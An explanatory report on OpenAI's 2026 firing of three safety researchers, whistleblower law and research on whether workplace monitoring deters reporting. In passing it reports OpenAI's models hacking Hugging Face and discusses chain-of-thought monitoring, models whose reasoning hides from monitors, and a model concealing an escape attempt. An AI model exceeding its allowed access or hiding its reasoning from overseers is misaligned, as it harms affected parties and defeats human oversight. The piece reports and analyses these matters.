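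### Before the leak

Korbak and Balesni worked on monitoring chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. People can read this text to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. In 2025 the two led a paper urging companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI and three of its rivals.

In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs for models that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal against such designs, and Balesni shared it on OpenAI's Slack. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He told the Wall Street Journal that he discussed the second proposal with a board member and a senior executive, according to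 the reprint in Hindustan Times. He also said he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

Meanwhile, Korbak was arguing about how much access outsiders should get. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate for six days. METR was acting as a third-party assessor, an outside organisation that a company lets examine its models or safety practices. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak complained internally that METR would see too little. OpenAI made him METR's main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. METR's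 report came out on 26 August, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat.

Wang, who co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use), worried mainly about speed. She coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular.

All three voiced their views openly. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes a post in which Balesni put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

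### The investigation

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", though he too worried about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak.

The company's security investigators called in the three researchers, among others. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Greenblatt denies ever sharing confidential information with reporters. When the researchers unlocked their personal phones, the investigators saw that some of the three had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear.

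That setting was a problem for OpenAI, which could no longer check what its staff had told someone it suspected. But a missing message is weak evidence of a leak. Korbak told the Journal that people throughout Silicon Valley consider disappearing messages a "basic security best practice".

About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that the Journal broke the story on Thursday 1 October. The researchers say they did not tip off the press.

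### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's reply

The researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, and made the letter public on 8 October. The letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, asks the company for three things:

1. to keep a promise that Sam Altman made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access;
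2. to preserve people's ability to monitor its models;
3. to protect open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups, with clear rules on how staff may work with those groups.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They also said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust that the letter did not mention, and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

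OpenAI has mostly explained the three dismissals together. Only the researchers have described the reasons it gave each of them, and they say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Their accounts appear in the letter, in Hindustan Times and in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report.

| Researcher | Reason he or she reports hearing | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
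|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR in the wrong way, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out its rules for the investigation | Signal was unapproved, but using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets | He had permission, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | The same comment about Signal |
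| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She once had access for recruiting and asked IT to remove it; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |

OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once, and that they had mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluator. This other breach may be the strongest part of OpenAI's case, but the company has not disclosed the details, so outsiders can only guess what it was. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers' letter mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo. They say that the rumour rests on a mistaken assumption and that nobody at OpenAI ever raised it with them.

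OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private and saw no use in a public exchange. Explaining how someone mishandled a secret might also require the company to reveal it. Those are fair reasons for saying little in public, but they don't explain why OpenAI would not give the researchers the details in writing, as Balesni has publicly invited it to do. An at-will employer usually doesn't have to give a dismissed employee such an explanation.

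### Was the stated reason a pretext?

The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks it probably was. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he argues that OpenAI gave each researcher a different and weak reason, yet dismissed all three at the same hour. The timing is weak evidence, because one investigation can uncover different breaches by different people, and a company worried about leaks would want to cut off their access together.

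Wang's dismissal looks more suspicious. OpenAI says it had no problem with her access to the inbox, and in its 9 October statement it promised to stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If she opened one email by accident and reported it at once, she made a very clear good-faith mistake. The company has a much better case if she opened many. OpenAI holds the email system's access log, which may well show which of these happened.

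Some evidence also supports the company. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the pacing petition, and there is no report that OpenAI dismissed the others for it. Altman has endorsed pacing, and the research leaders say they share the dismissed researchers' views on monitoring. It would therefore be odd for OpenAI to single out these three for those opinions.

OpenAI had a more plausible motive for objecting to Korbak's and Balesni's contact with outsiders, and it hardly denies objecting, since it says the contact broke clear policies. The researchers say in their letter that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". If so, it will be hard for OpenAI to show that the rules were clear and for Korbak to show that he followed them.

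How OpenAI treated other employees would be better evidence than either side's description of the rules. Its investigators interviewed some of them too. The rule looks like an excuse if some of those interviewed had used Signal with outside researchers and kept their jobs, but it looks genuine if OpenAI dismissed everyone it caught doing so, whatever their opinions.

### What the law might protect

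No court or agency appears to have ruled on the dismissals by early December 2026, and there is no public sign of a lawsuit or formal complaint. Any claim would depend heavily on which channel the researcher used.

| What the researcher did | Protection he or she might argue | Fact that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni shared the proposal on Slack with two dozen staff, including the chief scientist | SB 53, or Labor Code section 1102.5 | Whether he warned of a specific catastrophic danger or a breach of law, or only argued for a better design |
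| Balesni discussed his own proposal with a board member and an executive | The same two laws | What he told them, and whether either had authority over him |
| Balesni and colleagues wrote that proposal together | Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act | Whether they tied it to their own working conditions |
| Korbak complained internally about METR's access | SB 53 or section 1102.5 | Whether he told someone with authority that the limits would break a law or hide a catastrophic danger |
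| Korbak talked to Greenblatt on Slack and Signal | Probably none | Whether OpenAI had authorised what he shared, which would undermine its stated reason |
| All three published the letter | None against the dismissals | It came afterwards, so it can't have caused them |

Balesni has the most promising argument, which rests on SB 53. He tested models for misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against people's intentions, so he probably counts as a covered employee. But the law protects his warning only if it concerned a specific catastrophic danger that he reasonably believed OpenAI was creating. A warning that a named model could hide an escape attempt from its monitors would help him much more than a general case for keeping models' reasoning readable. His public estimate of the chance of extinction would help him little because it concerns AI as a whole.

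Even if he met that requirement, he would have to show that the warning contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. The phrase "not the sole reason" is awkward for a company in that position because it is a concession that Signal was one of the reasons, with no indication of how much the others mattered.

Korbak's conversations with METR are harder to protect. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, said existing law protects Californians who raise concerns with the government or inside the company, but not those who tell private third parties or the press. He knew of no law covering disclosures to outside safety organisations, thought there probably shouldn't be one, and withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. Korbak can answer that OpenAI had invited METR in, so his messages look more like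 work than a leak. That is a good reason not to fire him, but it doesn't give the messages legal protection.

Whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn took a broader view of the law in 2024, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Open letter from OpenAI employees highlights concerns around oversight and whistleblower protections*. He said that public-policy exceptions in about 45 states, including California, should cover someone with a valid concern about a catastrophe even if no law has been broken. Courts have usually required a specific statute, though SB 53 might now supply one. Kohn was also talking about reports to the authorities, which do not include METR.

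Wang would have a different difficulty, because the reason she gives for her dismissal has nothing to do with anything she said. She would first have to identify a protected report and then connect it to her dismissal. Her signature on the petition is the most visible candidate, but Section 7 gives it only weak protection, and leading a programme might make her a manager, whom the Act excludes.

The phone searches raise a separate question under Labor Code section 980. A request limited to chats with Greenblatt would fit the exception for misconduct investigations fairly well, but a search of the rest of the phone would not. The exception also restricts how a company uses what it finds, so the researchers could object that OpenAI searched for a leak and then dismissed people over a phone setting. OpenAI would reply that using an unapproved app was part of the same misconduct.

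No public account mentions any of the three going to the attorney general or using the Integrity Line, which are among the routes the law protects most clearly. That is understandable, because they were arguing with colleagues about how to build and inspect models, and few people in that position think they need a hotline. They have until about the end of March 2027 to bring a Section 7 charge.

### Congress and the outside assessors

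On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that their letter contains 11 sets of questions, including what the three researchers shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI has fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The Democrats asked for answers by 13 November. No reply appears to be public, and a letter from individual members of Congress can't compel one.

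The letter, citing The New York Times, also describes an earlier warning. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, staff raised the concern internally with the right people and nothing changed, which may help to explain why some researchers worked so hard to bring in outsiders.

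On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine parts of its safety work. But according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors have no access to Slack, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. All three dismissed researchers say the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were already negotiating with the company for small improvements in access.

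Apollo's terms matter most to employees. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may say that OpenAI refused. This rule helps keep Apollo from publishing office gossip as fact. But if an engineer tells Apollo about a skipped evaluation, Apollo can publish her warning only if her employer confirms it or Apollo can verify it, perhaps from records it may not be able to see.

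### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and Izmailov had also spent time on it.

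*OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, relays Aschenbrenner's account, which is only one side of the story. Aschenbrenner says he shared a memo with outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts, and that OpenAI called this a leak. He also says the company objected to his discussing AI policy with outsiders, and that several dozen former colleagues confirmed such talks were normal. He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him because he had taken concerns about its security to the board.

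Aschenbrenner's account closely resembles Balesni's. Both men say they approached the board, then shared a redacted document with an outside expert. But Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which act led to his dismissal, so outsiders could judge whether it deserved dismissal, and many thought it did not. OpenAI has given outsiders much less information about the 2026 dismissals. thezvi suggests that the earlier case may have influenced how OpenAI handled this one, but this is plausible rather than proven.

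### Are OpenAI's remaining staff afraid to speak?

Korbak told the Journal that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that staff will be too scared to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, also expects the firings to discourage dissent.

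These claims are believable, but they are mostly second-hand testimony. Korbak did not say how many colleagues he had heard from, and people who are angry about a dismissal are more likely to contact the person dismissed. He and Wang also have an interest in showing that OpenAI did harm, while OpenAI has an interest in showing the opposite when it says that spirited and highly critical safety debates happen there every day. thezvi noted that current employees had not commented publicly, which could be due to fear or ordinary caution about a dispute that may reach court.

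OpenAI could measure some of this by comparing how often staff challenged safety decisions on Slack, or contacted outside assessors, in the months before and after the dismissals. A fall would be better evidence of fear than anyone has now, though it would not be proof, since staff might have moved their objections to private conversations or had less to object to. The testimony could still matter in court, because a judge considering early relief under SB 53 must weigh the effect on colleagues.

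Staff may become more cautious even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, because they don't know what the undisclosed breach was and can't tell which of their own habits resemble it. An engineer who has messaged someone at METR on Signal has reason to stop, and perhaps to stop talking to METR at all. Clear rules would reduce this uncertainty. A research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, but the company does not appear to have published any rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups.

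## Does monitoring make employees less likely to report?

Monitoring probably makes some employees less likely to report, but the direct evidence is limited and none of it comes from AI companies. There is stronger experimental evidence that people disclose more when nobody can be sure what they said. Many employees also stay silent because they don't expect reporting to change anything, and less monitoring wouldn't help with that.

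Such a chilling effect is hard to measure because it consists of concerns that employees don't raise. The dismissed OpenAI researchers believe their former colleagues are holding back, but a quiet Slack channel could mean either that employees are afraid to speak or that they have no concerns.

### When is a report worth the risk?

Suppose the engineer who noticed the skipped evaluation is deciding whether to report it anonymously. If she believes her employer watches its systems, she will expect a higher chance of being identified. She then has to weigh that chance, and what it would cost her, against the good her report might do. As a rough rule, she speaks if

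p × V > q × C

where *p* is the chance that someone with the power to act listens, *V* is how much that matters to her, *q* is the chance that the company identifies her, and *C* is what she expects to lose if it does.

Suppose an employee values a proper evaluation at 100 points and gives her report a 20% chance of being heard, so its expected benefit is 20 points. She expects to lose 80 points if the company identifies her. If she thinks the chance of that is 10%, her expected loss is 8 points, and she reports. Then she reads that security staff can match a complaint against Slack messages and access logs, and she raises her estimate to 50%. Her expected loss is now 40 points, so she keeps quiet, as she would at any estimate above 25%.

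The company could make her willing to report again without reducing its monitoring. If it acted on reports often enough for her to expect a 60% chance of being heard, her report would be worth 60 points and she would send it even though she felt watched. She would also send it if she trusted the company's ban on retaliation enough to put her possible loss at only 30 points, because her expected loss would then fall to 15.

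In an open channel, *q* is already 100% because she posts under her own name, so monitoring can't raise it. But before posting, she might want to ask a friend in a direct message whether the evaluation really was skipped. If monitoring makes her afraid to ask, she may never become sure enough to post.

Employees' beliefs about monitoring affect their willingness to report more than the monitoring itself does. Secret surveillance deters nobody until staff find out about it, and a company that never searches messages can still frighten employees who think it does.

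The rule is a simplification. People don't calculate before they speak, and conscience can make *V* very large. *p* and *q* can also rise together. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), a paper in economic theory, considers an organisation whose leaders rely on an employee to report a misbehaving manager. If the leaders intervene whenever she reports, the manager can tell from the intervention that she spoke, so he can threaten her in advance. Leaders who respond too readily may therefore stop receiving reports. The paper proposes making the response less predictable, so that an intervention doesn't prove that somebody complained.

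Research on silence at work similarly separates the two sides of the inequality. According to *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, scholars call silence "acquiescent" when people would like to speak but expect nothing to change, and "defensive" when they fear the consequences. Monitoring should mainly increase defensive silence, so cutting it back may make little difference if staff are silent because they expect nothing to change.

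### Direct evidence on monitoring and voice

The study closest to the question surveyed 100 employees of German publishers and travel companies, none of them senior managers. Researchers asked how far digital technology was transforming their company, whether they felt constantly watched through technology, and how often they gave managers their opinions. Among employees who felt little watched, each extra point of digital change on a seven-point scale was associated with speaking up about a tenth of a point more on a five-point scale, apparently because the change made them more eager to learn. There was no such link among employees who felt heavily watched.

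This fits a chilling effect but doesn't establish one. Respondents described both the monitoring and their own behaviour at one point in time, and a single question measured how watched they felt. A manager who watches staff closely may also ignore their suggestions, and that could be why they stay quiet. The survey was also about everyday opinions on the company, the department and people's own jobs. An employee who stops suggesting improvements to the booking system might still report a danger to life.

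An experiment can separate the effect of monitoring from that of a manager's other habits. Mauren Wolff, Cornelia Niessen and colleagues gave 886 people descriptions of monitoring systems and varied the details, according to *Article published* (2025), a summary of the study by the German university FAU. When managers could see the data, participants felt a greater invasion of privacy, worried more about being evaluated and were less willing to accept the system. This suggests that a company could reduce these concerns by limiting who sees the data, without collecting less. But the participants were imagining a workplace, and the summary includes no result on speaking up. A scenario study of speaking up would still measure only intentions, and *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) distinguishes intending to blow the whistle from doing it.

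A lasting record can discourage people from asking questions even if nobody is watching. *Personal Productivity and Well-being* (2021) describes research on the shift to remote work in which some employees said they had become more hesitant to ask questions that might look stupid, because chat kept everything in writing. Others spent a long time polishing a question before they sent it. Safety concerns often start as questions of this kind. An engineer who asks the launch channel whether an evaluation ran under another name risks looking foolish to everyone in it, and that risk may deter her more than fear of the security team.

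Some employees who feel watched move their conversations elsewhere instead of falling silent. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Tech Labor*, interviewed 44 people who had organised workers at 28 American workplaces, most of them full-time staff at technology companies. The interviewees were well aware that managers monitored Slack and social media for union activity. One engineer pointed out that the company's productivity software recorded every keystroke, so managers could look up who had typed "union". To avoid this, organisers used Signal, Discord or Slack workspaces that the employer did not run.

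Moving to secure tools excluded colleagues who were less comfortable with technology, and heavy precautions made some members feel that the group didn't trust them. Safety concerns raise a further problem. Organisers mainly need to reach each other, but an engineer worried about a launch needs to reach someone who can stop it, and that person probably isn't in her Signal group. If fear of monitoring moves the discussion to private phones, employees may talk as much as before while the company hears less. They may also break company rules on unapproved channels.

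Everyone interviewed had gone ahead and organised, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how many people stayed silent because of monitoring.

### What the larger studies of monitoring measured

Psychologists have studied workplace monitoring for decades, but mostly to find out whether it makes people work harder or feel worse. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, pooled results from 70 independent samples in a meta-analysis of earlier studies. They report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

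| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting company resources | 0.09 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress. The effects may be somewhat larger in real workplaces, since Siegel and colleagues found that laboratory studies probably understate the relationship for satisfaction, stress and performance. Another 2022 meta-analysis also found more stress and no gain in performance, but better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively. König reviewed the research again in 2025 and still found little sign that surveillance improves performance, according to Scientific American.

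Siegel and colleagues did not measure voice or whistleblowing. Stressed, dissatisfied people might speak up less, but dissatisfaction can also give them something to complain about. The results do weaken the productivity argument for monitoring, since an AI company that reads its researchers' messages to make them more productive has little evidence that this works. These studies don't test the separate argument that monitoring improves security.

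### Surveillance outside work

The best-known evidence of a chilling effect comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013 newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the news. Views fell at once, and the longer-term trend turned downwards. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, and hardly any of these readers can have been in real danger, so the fall suggests that people avoid lawful behaviour when they think someone may be watching.

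The Wikipedia study has an advantage over the workplace surveys because it recorded what people did rather than what they told a researcher. But it measured reading, not speaking, and its subjects feared a government rather than an employer. An employee has more reason to be cautious in some ways, since her employer can easily identify her and can end her income without breaking any law. But she has probably known for years that the company can read its own Slack, so she may have no new shock to react to, and she may feel responsible for a model she helped build, both of which could make her less cautious. The study makes a chilling effect at work more believable, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be.

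### What happens when reporting becomes safer

The strongest evidence that fear of identification suppresses reports comes from garment workers in Bangladesh. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,245 workers at two plants by phone and randomly assigned them to different ways of answering questions about harassment by their supervisors. Some answered directly. For others, the system recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said, and the workers knew this. A supervisor who saw a complaint next to a worker's name could not tell whether the worker had made it.

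| Type of harassment | Share reporting it when asked directly | Increase with random complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% |

The increases are in what workers meant to report, after the researchers subtracted the automatic complaints. Suppose an AI company asks 1,000 employees whether they know of a required safety test that it skipped, and records 200 of them as "yes" at random. If 5% of the other 800 also answer yes, the company gets 240 yeses. It can subtract the 200 automatic ones and divide the remaining 40 by 800 to get 5%. But anyone on the list of 240 has only about a one in five chance of having meant yes.

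Boudreau and colleagues also tried leaving out the names of workers' supervisors and production teams, which is closer to what a hotline does when it strips out identifying data. This did not significantly increase reporting. Perhaps workers doubted that it would protect them from a caller who already had their phone number. If AI researchers think the same way, a promise not to collect metadata may reassure fewer of them than the company hopes.

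The experiment varied how safe it was to answer, not how closely the employer watched, and Bangladeshi garment workers have far less bargaining power than AI researchers. The method also suits yes-or-no questions better than technical warnings. A company's leaders could learn from it that about 50 people know of a skipped test, but not which test was skipped. Still, workers in every group had the same experiences to report, so the experiment isolates the effect of the reporting method, which surveys about monitoring don't do.

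Employees also seem more likely to report when retaliation would hurt them less. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that employees filed more workplace-safety complaints with the federal regulator when their states raised unemployment benefits. Higher benefits make losing a job less painful, which lowers *C* in the inequality, without changing how closely anyone is watched.

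### Do hotlines lead to anything?

Companies whose employees use internal reporting systems more seem to face fewer lawsuits and pay less to settle them. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. They measured use by how many reports employees filed, how detailed the reports were, and how often managers followed them up. A one-standard-deviation increase in use, roughly the gap between an average company and one with more use than five-sixths of the others, was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1% less paid in settlements, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%, according to NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of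 Healthy Companies*.

Stubben and Welch argue in a 2018 article, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, that more reports don't necessarily mean more problems, because they may show that managers are trying to catch problems early. This is a useful correction to executives who, according to NAVEX, set a goal of zero reports, since a company can reach that goal by not telling anyone that the hotline exists.

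But the figures don't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. The data also came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines, including the one Anthropic uses. Lawsuits are a poor measure of AI safety too, since a developer could take a serious risk for years without anyone having grounds to sue.

Some hotlines don't work at all. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) describes a field study in which Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School submitted four reports of alleged misconduct to each of nearly 250 companies. About one in five had an obstacle such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced, according to ProMarket. An employee who runs into one of these obstacles may reasonably conclude that nobody wants to hear from her, whether or not she worries about monitoring.

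Nobody appears to have published a similar test of AI companies' hotlines. It would be cheap to run, but it would show only whether someone answers. A hotline would pass if its staff replied within two days, even if they then deferred to the managers who approved the launch.

### What happened to people who reported

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%. These figures are ranges because the sources were unclear in some cases.

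These people spoke up despite doubts on both sides of the inequality. Beri and Baker found fear of retaliation in at least 43% of the cases and a lack of trust that anyone would act in at least 40%. Social pressure was present in at least 47%. At least 87% seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, which may explain why they spoke up when self-interest would have kept them quiet.

Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of the four were later identified. Beri and Baker warn against reading much into this, because anonymous cases are less likely to become famous. The same bias probably inflates the retaliation figures, since a firing is more likely to attract attention than a report that a company quietly dealt with.

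Economists traced up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act, a US law that rewards those who expose fraud against the government, and found that their annual income fell in the long run by about 8.6%, or $6,500. On average they could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of such losses. An AI researcher who reports a dangerous but lawful model can expect no comparable reward and may have more to lose. When Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, he risked about $2 million of equity, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI.

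#### How many report internally first?

Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. The SEC figure that AIWI cites for reporting internally first is higher, at three-quarters. The difference is not surprising, because the samples have little in common. A fifth of Beri and Baker's cases came from intelligence agencies.

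Both figures leave out everyone whose internal report succeeded, since those people had no reason to go further and so never appeared in a newspaper or an SEC award. They also leave out everyone who reported internally, got nowhere and gave up. The figures therefore show that many people who report externally had first reported internally, but not how often internal reporting works.

AIWI also examined more than 70 AI and technology cases and published 22 of them. Six involve named people, and 16 involve insiders who spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. All six named people tried internal channels first, and AIWI credits each with some change at the company. Three of the six founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company he criticised. Another, Lukasz Krupski, faced surveillance and sanctions at Tesla, where he had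 reported safety concerns. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 but has not found another job.

AIWI drew only on public sources, and a case is more likely to become public if it had some effect. AIWI did not ask the companies for their side. Several of the named cases, such as Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook, have little to do with frontier models. The review is best read as a set of examples, since it can't be used to estimate an employee's chances of success.

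The anonymous cases show that monitoring hasn't silenced everyone. In one, an insider told journalists that OpenAI was using a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. The insiders in all 16 cases went to journalists, although most US whistleblower laws don't cover disclosures to them. Some may have distrusted their company's channels, as AIWI suggests, but others may have wanted public attention that no hotline could provide.

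### Reasons to doubt that monitoring is the main problem

Managers may silence employees more effectively than monitoring software does. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* lists the practices that researchers most often connect with silence: abusive or dismissive supervision, a habit of ignoring suggestions, a lack of channels for raising concerns, and treating dissent as disloyalty in promotion decisions. Surveillance isn't on the list, though that may partly reflect what researchers chose to study. Still, an engineer whose director mocks her questions has a good reason to stop asking them in any channel.

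Employees' response to monitoring also seems to depend on how their employer treats them. In an experiment summarised by Advisory Board (2022), researchers varied how respectfully an administrator treated participants and whether they received the cash they had been promised. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated were less likely to cheat. The experiment measured cheating rather than silence, and one laboratory session can't reproduce years of working for the same company. But the result fits the numerical case, in which the engineer spoke up despite being monitored once she trusted the company to listen.

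The engineer can also use a dated warning in the launch channel as evidence, so a lasting record raises *q* but may lower *C*. Visibility can also encourage other people. One organiser whom Sum and colleagues interviewed became more comfortable supporting a union after seeing coworkers do so on the company's Slack, where managers could also see it.

Some monitoring spares employees the risk of reporting a problem themselves. For example, an automatic log of which evaluations ran, and when, could reveal a skipped test. This is a reason to record what happens to models, but not to read what employees write to each other about them.

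These objections make it unlikely that monitoring is the only cause of silence, or even the largest, but they don't show that it is harmless. Trust and surveillance also affect each other. If a company searches its employees' messages after a complaint, they may no longer trust it enough to speak up.

### What has anyone measured inside AI companies?

Nobody appears to have published data on whether monitoring changes how often AI company staff raise safety concerns. The public evidence consists of testimony from people in disputes with their employers, AIWI's conversations with insiders, and scores that outsiders give to company documents. The insiders who talk to AIWI are probably more worried than their colleagues, because worried employees have more reason to contact it.

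Scores based on company documents can mislead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI 75% for a strong "speak-up culture" because its framework promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, while the Future of Life Institute gave the company's reporting policy a very low score. Neither score measures whether anyone at xAI feels able to speak up. Five of AIWI's 16 anonymous cases came from xAI, which also faces Devin Kim's lawsuit.

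If outside reviewers ask staff whether monitoring deters them from reporting, the same fear can affect the answers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that employees may censor themselves in front of reviewers, partly because they worry about breaching confidentiality agreements and partly because they may benefit financially if the model launches. It suggests anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear explanation of what staff may say. These precautions are sensible, but the paper does not test whether they work on AI researchers.

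Counts of public cases don't show whether monitoring deters reporting either. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no publicly known whistleblowing or retaliation incidents at Anthropic or OpenAI since that summer, and none on record at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. That doesn't show that DeepSeek's staff speak more freely than OpenAI's. California's first official summary of AI whistleblower reports will be just as hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that employees saw few dangers or that few dared to report them.

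## What could lawmakers and companies change?

Congress could fill the largest gap in the law by protecting employees in every state who report serious dangers that aren't illegal. A bipartisan bill pending since May 2025 would do this, but it would not limit how employers search their own systems to find out who made a report. No other federal AI bill appears to limit these searches either. Companies could adopt most such limits themselves at little cost, and could give staff access to reporting channels run by an outside party.

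### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Chuck Grassley of Iowa. It would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system. It would also protect reports of an "AI violation", meaning either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

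Under the bill, the reporter would need only a reasonable belief. The bill covers current and former employees and contractors, whether or not their duties include managing risk. It applies to anyone who pays them for work, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. The contractor with the pathogen result, whom SB 53 doesn't cover, would have a claim if the developer paid him directly.

An employee could report to her supervisor or to anyone else at the company who she reasonably believes has authority to investigate or deal with the problem. As in California, a question in the launch channel could count as a report. Outside the company, she could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress, but not to a journalist.

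As under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

The bill's time limits could mislead an employee. The bill allows six years or more to sue, but the employee must first complain to the Labor Department, under a procedure borrowed from an aviation law that allows only 90 days. Someone who waits a year may have missed that deadline and so be unable to sue.

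Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the bill places very little burden on companies, because they only have to refrain from retaliating. The main cost is litigation. The bill defines AI broadly enough to cover banks and hospitals as well as frontier developers, so some ordinary employment disputes would become AI whistleblower cases. Employees would still have to connect their reports to a federal law, a specific danger or a security lapse.

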